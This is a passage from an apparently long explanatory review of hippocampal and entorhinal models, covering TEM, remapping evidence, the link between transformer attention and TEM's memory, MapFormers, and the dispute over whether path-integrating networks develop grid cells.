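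The model also explains why a cell's preferred lap should be more stable than its preferred spot. In a second version of the track with different objects, a p unit's preferred spot has to move to wherever its object now is. But the objects are the same on every lap, so the unit's preferred lap depends on the structural input, which is the same on both tracks. Hippocampal cells in the mice also kept their preferred lap while their preferred spot moved.

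TEM also predicts that if part of a virtual track looked different on each of the four laps, every hippocampal cell active there would become specific to one lap, while some entorhinal cells would still fire regardless of the lap number.

### Do place cells keep their relation to grid cells?

If TEM is right, remapping is only partly random, although neuroscientists have often described it as random. For example, a grid cell might fire at 20, 60 and 100 cm along a track, and a place cell at 60 cm. On a second track, the grid cell's fields shift to 30, 70 and 110 cm. If the place cell depends on the grid cell, it should now fire near whichever of those three positions has suitable sensory input. Its field could easily end up next to those of a different set of place cells. If remapping were independent of the grid cell, the place cell would be just as likely to fire at 50 cm, halfway between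 two of the grid cell's fields.

Whittington and colleagues tested this on recordings from two earlier experiments. In the first, seven rats foraged in two boxes, each a metre square, that differed in texture, appearance and smell. In the second, four mice foraged in a real box and a virtual one, each 60 cm square. For every pair of a place cell and a grid cell from the same animal, they measured how strongly the grid cell fired where the place cell fired most in each environment. They then correlated these values between the two environments. To estimate what chance would produce, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with the place cells' peaks moved to other positions.

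| | Rats | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of cells, strict criteria | 115 | 64 |
| Correlation between environments | r = 0.322 (p < 0.01) | r = 0.273 (p < 0.05) |
| Pairs of cells, loose criteria | 255 | 148 |
| Correlation between environments | r = 0.63 (p < 0.05) | r = 0.544 (p < 0.05) |

The strict figures measure the size of the effect better. For these, the researchers replaced each grid cell's recorded map with the ideal lattice that fitted it best, so a cell could not raise the correlation just by firing a lot in both boxes. They also left out place cells that fired near the walls, because border cells might have been driving them. Squaring the correlations suggests that a grid cell's firing at a place cell's peak in one environment accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in its firing at that place cell's peak in the other environment for rats, and 7 per cent for mice.

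This correlation is weak, but TEM's units gave a similar one (0.31). If all the grid cells belonged to one module, the correlation should be nearly perfect. With several modules, a place cell may depend on some grid cells and not others, and the unrelated pairs lower the correlation. A second measure, the distance from the place cell's peak to the nearest grid field, was significant in the rats and just missed the usual threshold in the mice (p = 0.0524).

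The result held under every combination of criteria the researchers tried, but there are reasons for caution. Each cell contributes to several pairs, so there are fewer independent observations than pairs. The paper's summary also describes the cells as simultaneously recorded, whereas under its methods section pairs could come from different sessions. *Generalisation of structural knowledge in the hippocampal-entorhinal system* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2018) had already reported a preserved relation between grid cells and place cells alongside the first version of the model, so the test was not new in 2020.

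The result also does not single out TEM, because we would expect the correlation from any model in which grid cells help to drive place cells. In *Hippocampal Remapping Is Constrained by Sparseness rather than Capacity*, Kammerer and Leibold (2014) studied a model in which grid cells drive place cells directly, and shifts in the grid give each environment what they call a new random assignment of place fields. Even in this model, a place cell should tend to fire where the grid cells that drive it are active. The correlation does count against remapping that is independent of the grid.

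A later paper, *Place cells in CA1 lack topographical organization of firing locations*, reports that among 4,140 place cells with stable firing in two environments, the positions of the cells' fields relative to one another did not carry over. This is compatible with TEM, because two place cells can each stay aligned with the grid while their fields move to different parts of it. In *Reproducible and predictable reorganization of place fields*, Lykken, Kanter and colleagues (2026) artificially excited a set of entorhinal cells, which makes place cells remap even when the animal has not gone anywhere new. When they excited the same cells on consecutive days, the place fields reorganised in similar ways. This is good evidence that the entorhinal cortex helps determine where place cells fire, but it does not test whether place cells stay aligned with the grid from one room to the next.

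### What the designers built in

TEM learns the values in g, but its designers decided a good deal beforehand, much of it by labelling the actions. A step north has the same label everywhere in a room, so the network does not have to learn that these steps are the same kind of move. This is a mild assumption for a walking rat, since head direction cells and the sense of its own movement could supply something similar. It is a stronger assumption for families, because the labels already show which pairs of people are related in the same way, although the network still has to learn how "aunt or uncle" combines with other relations.

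The designers also separated structure from sensation and made p the product of the two. Some of the model's resemblance to the brain follows from this architecture. Because p depends on the objects and g carries over between worlds, the hippocampal units were likely to remap more than the entorhinal ones. The forms that g takes are more informative, because the architecture does not dictate lattices, stripes or borders.

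Connections between neurons strengthen in roughly the way that Hebbian learning requires, but TEM learns its slow weights by carrying errors back through 25 steps of experience, or 100 in the lap task. Nobody knows whether brains do anything equivalent. Whittington and colleagues note that their scheme resembles an older one in which a network alternates between waking and sleeping phases, and they suggest that replay might help to organise experience into structures. They also say that TEM is not biophysically realistic. For instance, it performed best with two separate memory tables, although they presume that the brain has only one.

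### Rival models

The best-known alternative is the successor representation, the record of likely later places that Shea also considers. Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as an account of place cells. It counts later visits for less:

S(i, j) = Σₖ γᵏ × P(at j, k steps after i)

If a rat always runs from place 1 to place 4 of the corridor and γ is 0.5, the entries for place 1 are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A cell that codes for place 4 would fire weakly at place 1, and its firing would double with each step towards the end. If the rat started running the other way, the numbers would change even though the corridor had stayed the same. *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, a study of human vision and memory, contrasts this stored set of predictions with a full model of the world, which an agent uses to work out routes as it needs them.

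In its basic form, the successor representation must be relearned in each new room, because its entries refer to particular places. It would not predict the cat at the end of the loop if the rat had never taken the last step. TEM also depends on habits of movement, as the border units show, but it reuses its rules in new rooms.

Clone-structured graphs, which Dileep George and colleagues described in 2021, address the problem that different places can look the same. The model gives each observation several hidden copies, or clones, and learns which clone tends to follow which. If a corridor has two identical doors, one leading to a kitchen and the other to a bathroom, each door ends up with its own clone because different observations come before or after it. The model can produce cells specific to one lap in the same way, so Sun's results do not distinguish it from TEM. But it has no grid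 code and does not explain why a place cell should keep its relation to grid cells in a new room. The correlations in rats and mice are limited evidence, but they favour TEM on this point.

*Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that keeps the grid cells but has them learn very little. The connections among grid cells are fixed, and those from grid cells to the hippocampus are random and never change. The connections from the hippocampus back to the grid cells are set once, early in life. Together, these connections form a scaffold with a different stable state for each combination of positions across the grid-cell modules. Ten modules with 100 states each would give 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, stable states with about a thousand cells. The model remembers something by linking it to one of these states, much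 as memory champions link the items on a list to rooms in an imagined palace.

Chandra and colleagues' model solves a problem that TEM was not designed for. Many memory networks have a "cliff", a number of items beyond which they lose everything, including what they had already stored. In this model, recall is perfect until the number of items equals the number of hippocampal cells, and beyond that each memory gradually loses detail. Ila Fiete, the senior researcher on the project, calls the model a "first-draft model" in MIT's *how one brain circuit encodes memories both places and events*.

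The two models make different predictions about what happens when an animal learns something with an unfamiliar structure, such as a family tree. In TEM, the structural code itself is learned, so different entorhinal cells should come to fire together. In the scaffold model, the grid cells should keep the same relations to one another, and only what is attached to them should change. The torus that Gardner and colleagues found in waking and sleeping rats fits the scaffold model well, because it shows how rigid those relations are. It does not settle the question, since Whittington and colleagues allow that entorhinal cells other than grid cells might take on the new structure. Recording both kinds of cell while an animal learns a non-spatial task would be a fair test. The remapping data would not help much to distinguish the models, because a hippocampal cell with fixed connections from the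 grid should also keep some relation to it.

### Tests in people, and a second kind of map

If the entorhinal cortex has a reusable structural code, the same groups of cells should be active together in any two tasks with the same structure, even if one task is larger than the other. Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, looked for this with fMRI. Twenty-eight people spent four days learning which pictures were neighbours in four graphs. They were shown pairs of neighbours, never a whole graph. Two graphs were triangular lattices, of 36 and 42 pictures, and two consisted of "communities" of seven pictures. In the scanner, participants saw runs of three neighbouring pictures.

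The graphs differed in size, so the researchers could not match positions in one to positions in another. Instead, they looked for small blocks of brain tissue that became more or less active together. They found the patterns across blocks that explained most of the variation in activity for one graph, then measured how much of the variation for another graph the same patterns explained. They first tried the method on the mouse recordings from the remapping test, where it correctly showed that patterns among grid cells carry over between environments much better than those among place cells. The place cells' patterns also carried over slightly better than chance. This agrees with TEM, but the data had already been used to support it.

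In the right entorhinal cortex, activity for the lattices fitted patterns from the lattices better than patterns from the communities (t(27) = 4.2 at the peak). The same was true in a region the researchers had chosen in an earlier study (t(27) = 3.6). This is expected if the brain reuses a code for lattices. However, the comparison included each lattice's match with itself in other scanning runs as well as its match with the other lattice, so it does not test only transfer between sizes. Participants also learned both lattices on the first two days and both communities on the last two, so some of the shared activity might reflect when they learned them.

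TEM would also lead us to expect a shared code for the communities, but there was no clear sign of one. The method may have missed it, since it detected little consistency even between runs with the same community graph.

Whittington (2024) points out in *Unifying the mechanisms of the hippocampal and prefrontal cognitive maps* that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also seems to have a cognitive map, and that its activity differs from the hippocampal formation's during the same task. He and his colleagues have since used neural networks to explore how the prefrontal version might work. TEM stores its memory of the room in its connections, and the structural code moves through that memory. The prefrontal version instead holds the memory in its activity, which is divided into slots that each hold one item, and every move shifts the items from slot to slot. When such a network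 reaches the book in the four-place loop, it could be holding "cat" in the slot for one step west. It would then predict the cat by reading that slot, without retrieving anything from its connections.

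## How can a transformer come to have place-like and grid-like codes?

Engineers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to process language, without the brain in mind. Yet a transformer with a few changes develops units that resemble grid cells and place cells when trained on the prediction task used for TEM, a model designed to resemble the hippocampal formation. *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) reports this result and offers an explanation: recalling a memory in TEM is nearly the same calculation as self-attention in a transformer.

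### Attention as a weighted average

Self-attention looks up information by similarity. The network multiplies each item in a sequence by three tables of learned weights to get three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update an item, it compares that item's query with each of the other items' keys by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The better a key matches the query, the more its item's value contributes to the update.

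A function called softmax turns the similarities s₁, s₂ and so on into weights that add up to 1:

weight of item i = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

Suppose the stored values are "cat", "dog" and "tree", and their keys have similarities of 4, 1 and 0 to the query. Raising e to these powers gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The weights are therefore about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the result is mostly "cat". Simple proportions would have given 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so softmax exaggerates the lead of the best match. (Transformers usually divide the similarities by the square root of the key's length first, which these examples leave out.)

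A weighted average does not depend on the order of the items, so self-attention alone could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Transformers therefore give each item a position encoding, a vector that marks where it stands in the sequence. In the original design, each position has its own fixed pattern of sine and cosine values. This encoding depends only on the number of steps taken, so if a rat walks one step north, east, south and west, its fifth observation gets a different encoding from its first, although it made both in the same place.

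### Three changes to the transformer

Whittington and colleagues trained their transformer, TEM-t, to predict the next object on simulated floors where each place has four neighbours. They placed the objects at random, so that any spatial pattern in the network's units had to come from the way moves combine and not from similarities between nearby objects. They changed the standard transformer in three ways:

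1. Queries and keys depend only on the position encodings, and values depend only on the objects. Queries and keys also share one table of weights.
2. The network attends only to the past. The query comes from the present position, while the keys and values come from earlier steps.
3. Actions generate the position encodings. Each new encoding is σ(eWₐ), where e is the previous encoding, Wₐ is a learned table of weights for action a, and σ is a fixed function.

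The third change is to update the position encoding by path integration, much as TEM updates its structural code g. With all three changes, the network retrieves the observation it received when its position encoding was most similar to its current one.

For example, in the four-place loop from the previous section, the network has seen a cat, a dog, a tree and a book, and a step west has just brought its encoding back to (1, 0, 1, 0), which represents "bottom" and "left".

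| Stored object | Key | Similarity to the query | Weight | Weight if every encoding is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Dog | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Tree | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Book | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Doubling the encodings multiplies every similarity by four, so a network can sharpen its recall by learning larger weights. As in TEM, the tables Wₐ must bring the encoding back to the same value whenever the network returns to the same place.

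Like TEM, the model that Whittington and colleagues trained uses the current object to correct errors that build up in its position encodings. It stores a memory only if it does not already have one for that object in that position, because otherwise the places it visited most would dominate the average.

TEM-t also scales the similarities by the logarithm of the number of memories before applying softmax, because each additional memory takes a share of the weight. Without this scaling, a memory with a similarity of 4 gets a weight of 0.96 when there are two other memories with a similarity of 0, but only 0.35 when there are a hundred.

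### TEM's memory as attention

The derivation starts from TEM's memory table, M. In its simplest form, M is a sum over past steps, which adds the product of each pattern p with itself:

M = Σ pₛᵀpₛ

Here s runs over the past steps, and each p is a row of numbers. Passing a query q through M once gives

qM = Σ (q · pₛ) pₛ

Retrieval weights each stored pattern by its similarity to the query. This is attention without the softmax, with the stored patterns as both keys and values.

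In TEM, p contains every unit of the structural code g multiplied by every unit of the sensory code x. A query about the present place contains only g, repeated for every possible object. Its similarity to a stored pattern is then the similarity of the two structural codes, gₜ · gₛ, multiplied by the sum of the entries in xₛ. Reading the object back out of the recalled pattern multiplies this by the sum of the entries in gₛ. If the product of the two sums is the same number, α, for every memory, then

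TEM recalls: α Σ (gₜ · gₛ) xₛ

TEM-t recalls: Σ softmax(gₜ · gₛ) xₛ

In the four-place loop, every g adds up to 2 and every x adds up to 1, so α is 2. One pass through TEM's memory then returns 4 parts cat, 2 parts dog, 2 parts book and no tree. Cat is the largest part, but only half of the total. TEM gets a cleaner answer by sending the activity through M several times and suppressing weak units, while TEM-t's softmax gives one in a single pass.

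The derivation simplifies TEM, so TEM and TEM-t are closely related but not equivalent. It takes one pass through the memory instead of up to five, and it leaves out the function that suppresses weak units. It also treats M as a plain sum, although old memories fade in the full model, and it assumes that α is constant. Whittington and colleagues argue that training probably makes α constant, because otherwise the network would favour some memories over others regardless of its location. This argument is plausible, but they don't support it with a measurement.

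TEM's memory is a type of Hopfield network, a family of pattern-completing memories. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) had already shown that the update rule of a newer type of Hopfield network is the transformer's attention mechanism. Whittington and colleagues added the path-integrating position code, which most memory networks lack.

### What the position encodings looked like

After training, some units in the position encodings fired in lattices like those of grid cells, and others in parallel stripes like those of band cells. The lattices formed whether σ was linear or set negative values to zero.

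TEM's triangular lattices were partly suspect because they appeared on floors that were themselves triangular. TEM-t's main floors were square, so a triangular lattice there could not simply be a copy of the layout. However, its units vary in how closely they resemble grid cells. Whittington and colleagues ranked the units by "grid score", a standard measure of how closely a firing map follows a triangular lattice. They note that a score of 0.3 to 0.5 usually qualifies a cell as a grid cell, but their gallery includes every active unit that scored above zero. Training also penalised large values in the encodings, and such penalties can influence which lattice forms.

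TEM-t learned faster than TEM. The test was again to predict the object at a familiar place after arriving by a new link. TEM-t needed fewer examples to do this well, and each round of weight changes took less time. Whittington and colleagues stopped training after 20,000 rounds, while the original TEM could need up to 50,000. They call the difference stark, but they ran TEM's published code without optimising it for speed and warn that they "cannot claim this to be a fair comparison". They also say that TEM-t can store many more memories, but don't present results for this.

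### Memory units and place cells

The place-like units are in a different part of the network. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2020) showed how two groups of neurons could carry out attention. "Feature neurons" hold the query. Each "memory neuron" stands for one stored memory, and the connections to it from the feature neurons act as its key. The memory neurons compete through a softmax, and their connections back to the feature neurons supply the recalled pattern. One update of this circuit, with a suitable step size, is the same as attention.

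Krotov and Hopfield called it "tempting" to think of place cells as memory neurons, because place cells also combine many inputs into something stable. They did not simulate the idea, and they cautioned that the circuitry for memory retrieval is hard to isolate because the hippocampus does much else. Their model is biologically plausible only in a limited sense. It needs no connections that join more than two neurons, but it assumes that the connections between any two neurons are equally strong in both directions.

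In Whittington and colleagues' simulation, TEM-t's memory units were mostly silent and tended to fire in one compact part of the floor. To check this, the researchers measured how much of each unit's firing fell within its largest continuous patch. This measure separated the memory units from the grid-like units in the position encodings.

The resemblance to place cells follows quite directly from the design. In the loop, the memory unit for the cat has the encoding for the bottom left corner as its key, so it is strongly active only when the network's current encoding is close to that key. A network must learn a distinct encoding for each place to succeed at the task, and once it has, its memory units will have compact fields. Whittington and colleagues suspect that functions other than softmax would also produce place-like units, since correct prediction requires that only a few memories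 are active at a time, but they had not tested this. The lattices in the position encodings are more informative because the network's design does not require them.

Memory units could also reduce the number of units needed to link several brain areas. If TEM had 100 structural units and 50 sensory units, p would need 5,000 units to pair them all, and adding a third area with 20 units would raise this to 100,000. TEM-t would need only 20 more feature units, because one memory unit can point to a pattern in all three areas. This matches an older proposal that the hippocampus works as an index to patterns stored elsewhere in the brain. However, TEM-t still needs a new memory unit for every memory.

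### Why random remapping does not fit the animals

The memory units remap at random when the network enters a new environment, so two units with neighbouring fields in one environment are no more likely than any other pair to have neighbouring fields in the next. Place cells also remap, but less randomly. In the rat and mouse recordings that Whittington and colleagues analysed for the original TEM paper, place cells tended to keep their relation to grid cells from one environment to another. Whittington, Warren and Behrens therefore say that the memory units "cannot be the full picture".

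They suggest that the hippocampus also contains feature neurons that take their input from grid cells through fixed connections. Unlike the memory neurons, these would keep their relation to grid cells in every environment. A recording that mixed the two types would show a weak relation on average, as recordings from animals do.

In the original TEM, the average correlation is weak because each place cell depends on only some of the grid cells. If TEM is right, every place cell should stay aligned with some grid cells when the environment changes. If the TEM-t proposal is right, some place cells should stay aligned with the grid through successive changes of environment, and others should show no alignment. The average correlation cannot distinguish the two explanations, but following the same cells through several environments could help to do so.

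### What follows for other transformers

A shared code is weak evidence that two systems work alike, since different calculations can produce similar firing patterns. Whittington and colleagues say they base their claim of a close relationship between transformers and the hippocampus on the mathematics that connects TEM-t to TEM, not on a shared code. That mathematics relates one model to another, so it supports a conclusion about the brain only as far as TEM is a good model of the brain.

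The derivation also applies to an unusual transformer. A standard language model has no labelled actions or learned table for each action. Its position encodings typically record word order, and its queries and keys depend on both the words and their positions. The derivation does not imply that such a model will contain grid-like or place-like units.

Whittington and colleagues speculate that position encodings for language should reflect grammar, as TEM-t's reflect the layout of a floor. They note that this is unlikely to happen in the hippocampus, because people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand speech. They propose that the cortex might have a similar mechanism, with short-term memory neurons taking the place of hippocampal ones.

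### MapFormer

TEM-t would be difficult to use on large amounts of text. It multiplies its encoding by one table after another, so it lacks the ability to process a whole sequence at once, which is a large part of what makes transformers practical to train. Its designers also have to specify which inputs are actions. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) introduced a family of transformers to solve both problems.

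A MapFormer learns to convert every token, whether a move or an object, into a small movement (one number for a line, two for a floor) and then into angles. Each angle rotates a pair of units, like the hand on a dial, and the position encoding depends on the running total of these angles. For example, the network might learn that "east" turns a dial by 30 degrees, "west" turns it back by 30, and objects do not turn it at all. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), a common method in language models, instead turns the dial by the same amount for every token, such as 10 degrees.

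| Token | MapFormer: turn | MapFormer: total | RoPE: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| east | +30° | 30° | 10° |
| lamp | 0° | 30° | 20° |
| east | +30° | 60° | 30° |
| tree | 0° | 60° | 40° |
| west | −30° | 30° | 50° |

After the step west, the MapFormer's rotation angle is back to its value when the lamp appeared, so attention can retrieve the lamp. RoPE's total rotation reflects only the number of tokens that have gone by, which is five.

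A computer can calculate all the running totals at the same time, which removes the bottleneck. This works only when the order of the moves doesn't matter, as with moves across a floor. MapFormers can also learn family trees, where order does matter, but then they must process the sequence one step at a time.

A dial that turns 30 degrees per step is back at its starting point after 12 steps, so a single dial would confuse places 12 steps apart. MapFormers use several dials with different learned speeds, much as grid cell modules have different spacings. On a floor, a unit driven by one dial would be active in parallel stripes, like a band cell. But MapFormers are built to use rotations, which repeat by nature, so a repeating code in a MapFormer is weaker evidence of what training produces than TEM-t's lattices are. A MapFormer still has to learn which tokens are moves and how far each one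 turns the dials.

Rambaud and colleagues describe two versions of their model. The first keeps position in a separate vector and multiplies the similarity of two positions by the similarity of the tokens' content. They present it as a model of episodic memory, like TEM. The second rotates the queries and keys themselves, so position and content share the same units. They relate it to working memory and to the prefrontal model in which items shift from slot to slot. If the rotation angles were fixed, this second version would be identical to RoPE.

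### How well MapFormers generalise

Rambaud and colleagues trained the networks to predict objects on a floor 64 places wide, with half the places empty. They then tested the networks on a smaller, fuller floor and on a larger, emptier one with sequences twice as long. They counted only predictions about places the network had already visited.

| Network | Training conditions | Smaller, fuller floor | Larger, emptier floor |
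|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, four layers | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| CoPE, four layers | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Working-memory MapFormer, one-number movements | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Working-memory MapFormer, two-number movements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Episodic-memory MapFormer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The MapFormers had only one layer. CoPE also makes position depend on the input, but it can only count forwards, so it cannot represent a step back. The third row is the best evidence about why MapFormers succeed. The same network with one number for each movement scored 1.00 on a line but failed on a floor, as expected if it solves the task by tracking its position.

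The learned movements support this interpretation. The networks had no labels showing which tokens were moves, but they learned to assign almost no movement to objects and movements in opposite directions to opposite moves. Rambaud and colleagues left TEM, the model that inspired MapFormers, out of the comparison because it cannot process sequences in parallel and needs the actions to be specified in advance. The results therefore show an advantage only over other transformers.

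MapFormers also did well on two non-spatial tasks. In the first, the network had to copy a sequence of letters while ignoring blanks. When the researchers doubled the number of blanks, RoPE's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.22, while the MapFormers stayed at 1.00. CoPE and one other method did equally well, so this task does not require a map.

The second task used nested brackets of two kinds, such as "([])", and the network had to predict which brackets could come next. Single-layer MapFormers trained on sequences of 32 brackets nested up to four deep still performed almost perfectly on sequences four times as long and on brackets nested up to 12 deep. The rival networks needed a second layer to learn the training examples and then failed on longer or deeper ones. In the working-memory version, an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket produced opposite movements, and the two kinds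 of bracket moved the position along separate dimensions.

The results for ordinary language are much weaker. Rambaud and colleagues trained a 12-layer MapFormer and a similar network with RoPE on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The MapFormer's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, averaged 18.79, about 2 per cent lower than the RoPE network's 19.14. The MapFormer showed no clear improvement on a test of grammar, and the researchers conclude that its advantage probably does not come from handling syntax better. They trained at a modest scale and do not know how much it matters for language that the fast version ignores the order of moves. A small gain in prediction does not show that the network has learned a map of anything in the text.

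### A hippocampus-like role?

Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues more broadly that transformers in general fill a role like that of the hippocampal formation. In Seol's view, both bind separate elements into relations, retrieve a context from a partial cue and organise sequences of events. Seol calls the analogy functional, not anatomical, and accepts that attention heads, the parallel units of attention in a transformer, do not resemble hippocampal neurons. The analogy is part of Seol's argument that AI developers are wrong to use one architecture for everything, and that the transformer should be one module among several, alongside others for vision, hearing, working memory and control.

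Seol supports this position with existing literature rather than a new experiment. One of the main supports is the equivalence between attention and Hopfield networks. That equivalence holds even when the stored vectors have no spatial structure, so it makes a transformer comparable to a memory but gives no reason to think that the transformer contains a map.

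## If a network has place-like or grid-like units, does it have a map?

TEM's lattices formed in a network modelled on the hippocampal formation, but two groups had already reported grid-like units in more ordinary networks in 2018. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to navigate a two-dimensional arena from a series of velocities. A recurrent network's activity at one step feeds into its activity at the next, so it can keep a running total. After training, some units fired in lattices, some along the borders of the arena and some in bands. Cueva and Wei suggested that a recurrent circuit may naturally settle on such cells as an efficient way to represent space. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) points out, however, that the lattices were often square rather than triangular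 like a rat's.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on path integration and built it into an agent that had to find goals in virtual mazes. One layer developed units that looked like grid cells. When the researchers silenced grid-like units, the agent navigated worse.

The agent's decline doesn't show that it had a map and used it. Silencing a unit removes everything the unit contributes, as a lesion does in a rat, so the lattice may not have been what mattered. In simulated experiments on another set of path-integrating networks, units with no recognisable spatial pattern seemed to matter about as much as the grid-like and border-like ones. Banino's units may also not have been grid-like at all. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who later became the main defenders of this kind of model, found the units' patterns no more hexagonal than smoothed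 random noise, which also has blobs of a typical size and spacing.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often training on path integration produces grid-like units. They trained recurrent networks to track a simulated agent's position in a square arena, 2.2 metres on each side, from its starting position and velocities. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the type of network, the training procedure and many other settings. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid-like units before, so their sample should have been biased towards finding them.

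Most of the networks learned to track position with an error below 10 cm. Fewer than 10 per cent of these had possible grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough grid score to count. Even that figure may be too high, because a unit can score highly with a triangular pattern that never repeats.

The form in which the network had to report its position, called the target, made most of the difference.

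| Target | What the network has to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Two coordinates | None |
| Polar | A distance and an angle | None |
| Gaussian | The activity of simulated place cells, each with one smooth bump | None beyond what smoothed noise would give |
| Difference of Gaussians | The same, with a wider bump subtracted from each | Rare |
| Difference of softmaxes | The same, with both bumps rescaled before the subtraction | Common if the bumps have the right width |

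Some of the earlier papers described their target as a difference of Gaussians with equal amplitudes, but their code used a difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no lattices formed. They then searched for other differences of Gaussians that might work. Of 1,086 runs in the most promising range, one did better than the difference of softmaxes, but two more runs with the same settings and different random starting weights did poorly.

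Even the successful networks each developed grids with a single spacing, whereas a rat's entorhinal cortex has several modules with different spacings. The spacing also depended on the width chosen for the simulated place cells, so the networks did not predict the spacing in rats. Grids developed often with a width of 12 cm, but much less often with 11 cm or 13 cm. Real place cells vary in width, and many have more than one field. Networks trained with simulated place cells that varied in the same way tracked position just as accurately but did not develop grids.

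### Why the target matters

The explanation comes from a theory that Sorscher and colleagues had published in 2019. Any spatial pattern of firing is a sum of waves, and the theory says that training strengthens the waves that are most prominent in the target. For a target made by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one, the prominence of a wave in one dimension is proportional to

power(k) = [h₁w₁e^(−w₁²k²/2) − h₂w₂e^(−w₂²k²/2)]²

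Here h₁ and w₁ are the height and width of the narrow bump, h₂ and w₂ are those of the wide one, and k measures how tightly the wave repeats. A wave with k = 0 is flat. Suppose the narrow bump has a height and width of 1, and the wide bump has a width of 2.

| k | Narrow bump alone | Wide bump of height 1 subtracted | Wide bump of height 0.5 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
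| 1 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the first two targets, the flat pattern dominates, so no lattice should form. In the last column, the two bumps have equal areas and cancel out on average, so the flat pattern has no power and a repeating one dominates. A difference of softmaxes has much the same effect, because softmax makes each set of bumps sum to 1 before the subtraction. In two dimensions, waves with the dominant spacing can run in any direction. According to the theory, if units cannot have negative activity, training favours the combination of three waves that makes a triangular lattice.

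This calculation does not involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves shown that a shallow network with no velocity input can develop grid-like units when trained to reproduce these targets. A lattice in a trained path integrator may therefore reflect the outputs the programmer chose for training rather than how the network keeps track of its position.

### The reply and the rejoinder

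Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new simulations were entirely consistent with their theory. They argued that hexagonal grids appear robustly when the theory predicts them and don't appear when it predicts their absence. On this view, a survey in which most networks lack grids doesn't count against the theory, because most of the networks were trained on targets for which it predicts no grids.

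That defends the theory, but it gives up the simpler claim that path integration produces grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this by calling non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs (a bump with a dip around it) essential. But in the paper's highlights they write that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", and don't mention the outputs. Schaeffer's group objected mainly to this way of presenting the result. They accept that every network needs some tuning, but say that these choices had nothing to do with path integration.

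The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, responded to several points in the reply:

- Sorscher's group had found that lattices survived changes in the width of the simulated place cells, but had tried only widths from 11 to 13 cm, in networks with 4,096 units. Schaeffer's group repeated their own sweep, from 8 to 20 cm, with networks of that size and again found the lattices highly sensitive to width.
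- Sorscher's group had released code that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets. These lattices turned out to depend on a high learning rate, a particular training algorithm and heavy dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step.
- According to the theory, non-negative activity should favour hexagons over squares. In the rejoinder's simulations, the same networks developed both.

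When Schaeffer's group reduced or removed the dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network tracked its position just as well. This result is relevant to Banino's agent, whose grid-like units were also in a layer with heavy dropout. Changing the dropout is a better test of the lattice than silencing units, because the network without lattices still has all its units working. The test covers only path integration, though, and a lattice might still help an agent work out the direction of a distant goal.

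Both sides now agree that the target determines whether a lattice can form. They still disagree about how reliably one forms when the theory allows it, and the 2023 simulations are evidence against the stronger version of the theory.

Later models drop these targets and directly reward a good code for position. In one from Schaeffer's group, networks learned to path-integrate while keeping the codes for different places as far apart as possible, and they developed several grid modules. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, rewarding only efficient coding produces hexagonal grids whose axes point in different directions, and adding path integration aligns the axes. The review describes this as strong support for the view that an efficient, path-integrating code for position is enough to produce grid cells. Path integration may well be part of the explanation,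 then.

One referee of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* distinguishes two uses of models, which would have helped in the earlier dispute. A model can test whether a proposed function produces grid cells if we know the biological constraints, or show which constraints produce them if we know the function. Adjusting both until a grid pattern appears doesn't test either the function or the constraints.

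### Predicting the activity of mouse neurons

Another argument for these networks is that they predict recordings from real brains. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues fitted the firing maps of units in path-integrating networks to those of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex. The best networks explained nearly as much of the variation in the firing of one mouse's neurons as other mice's neurons did.

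Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled by this, since the networks had few grid-like units and only one spacing. They suspected that the networks did well because their activity varied in many independent ways, which gives a fitting procedure more to work with. They measured this variety with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

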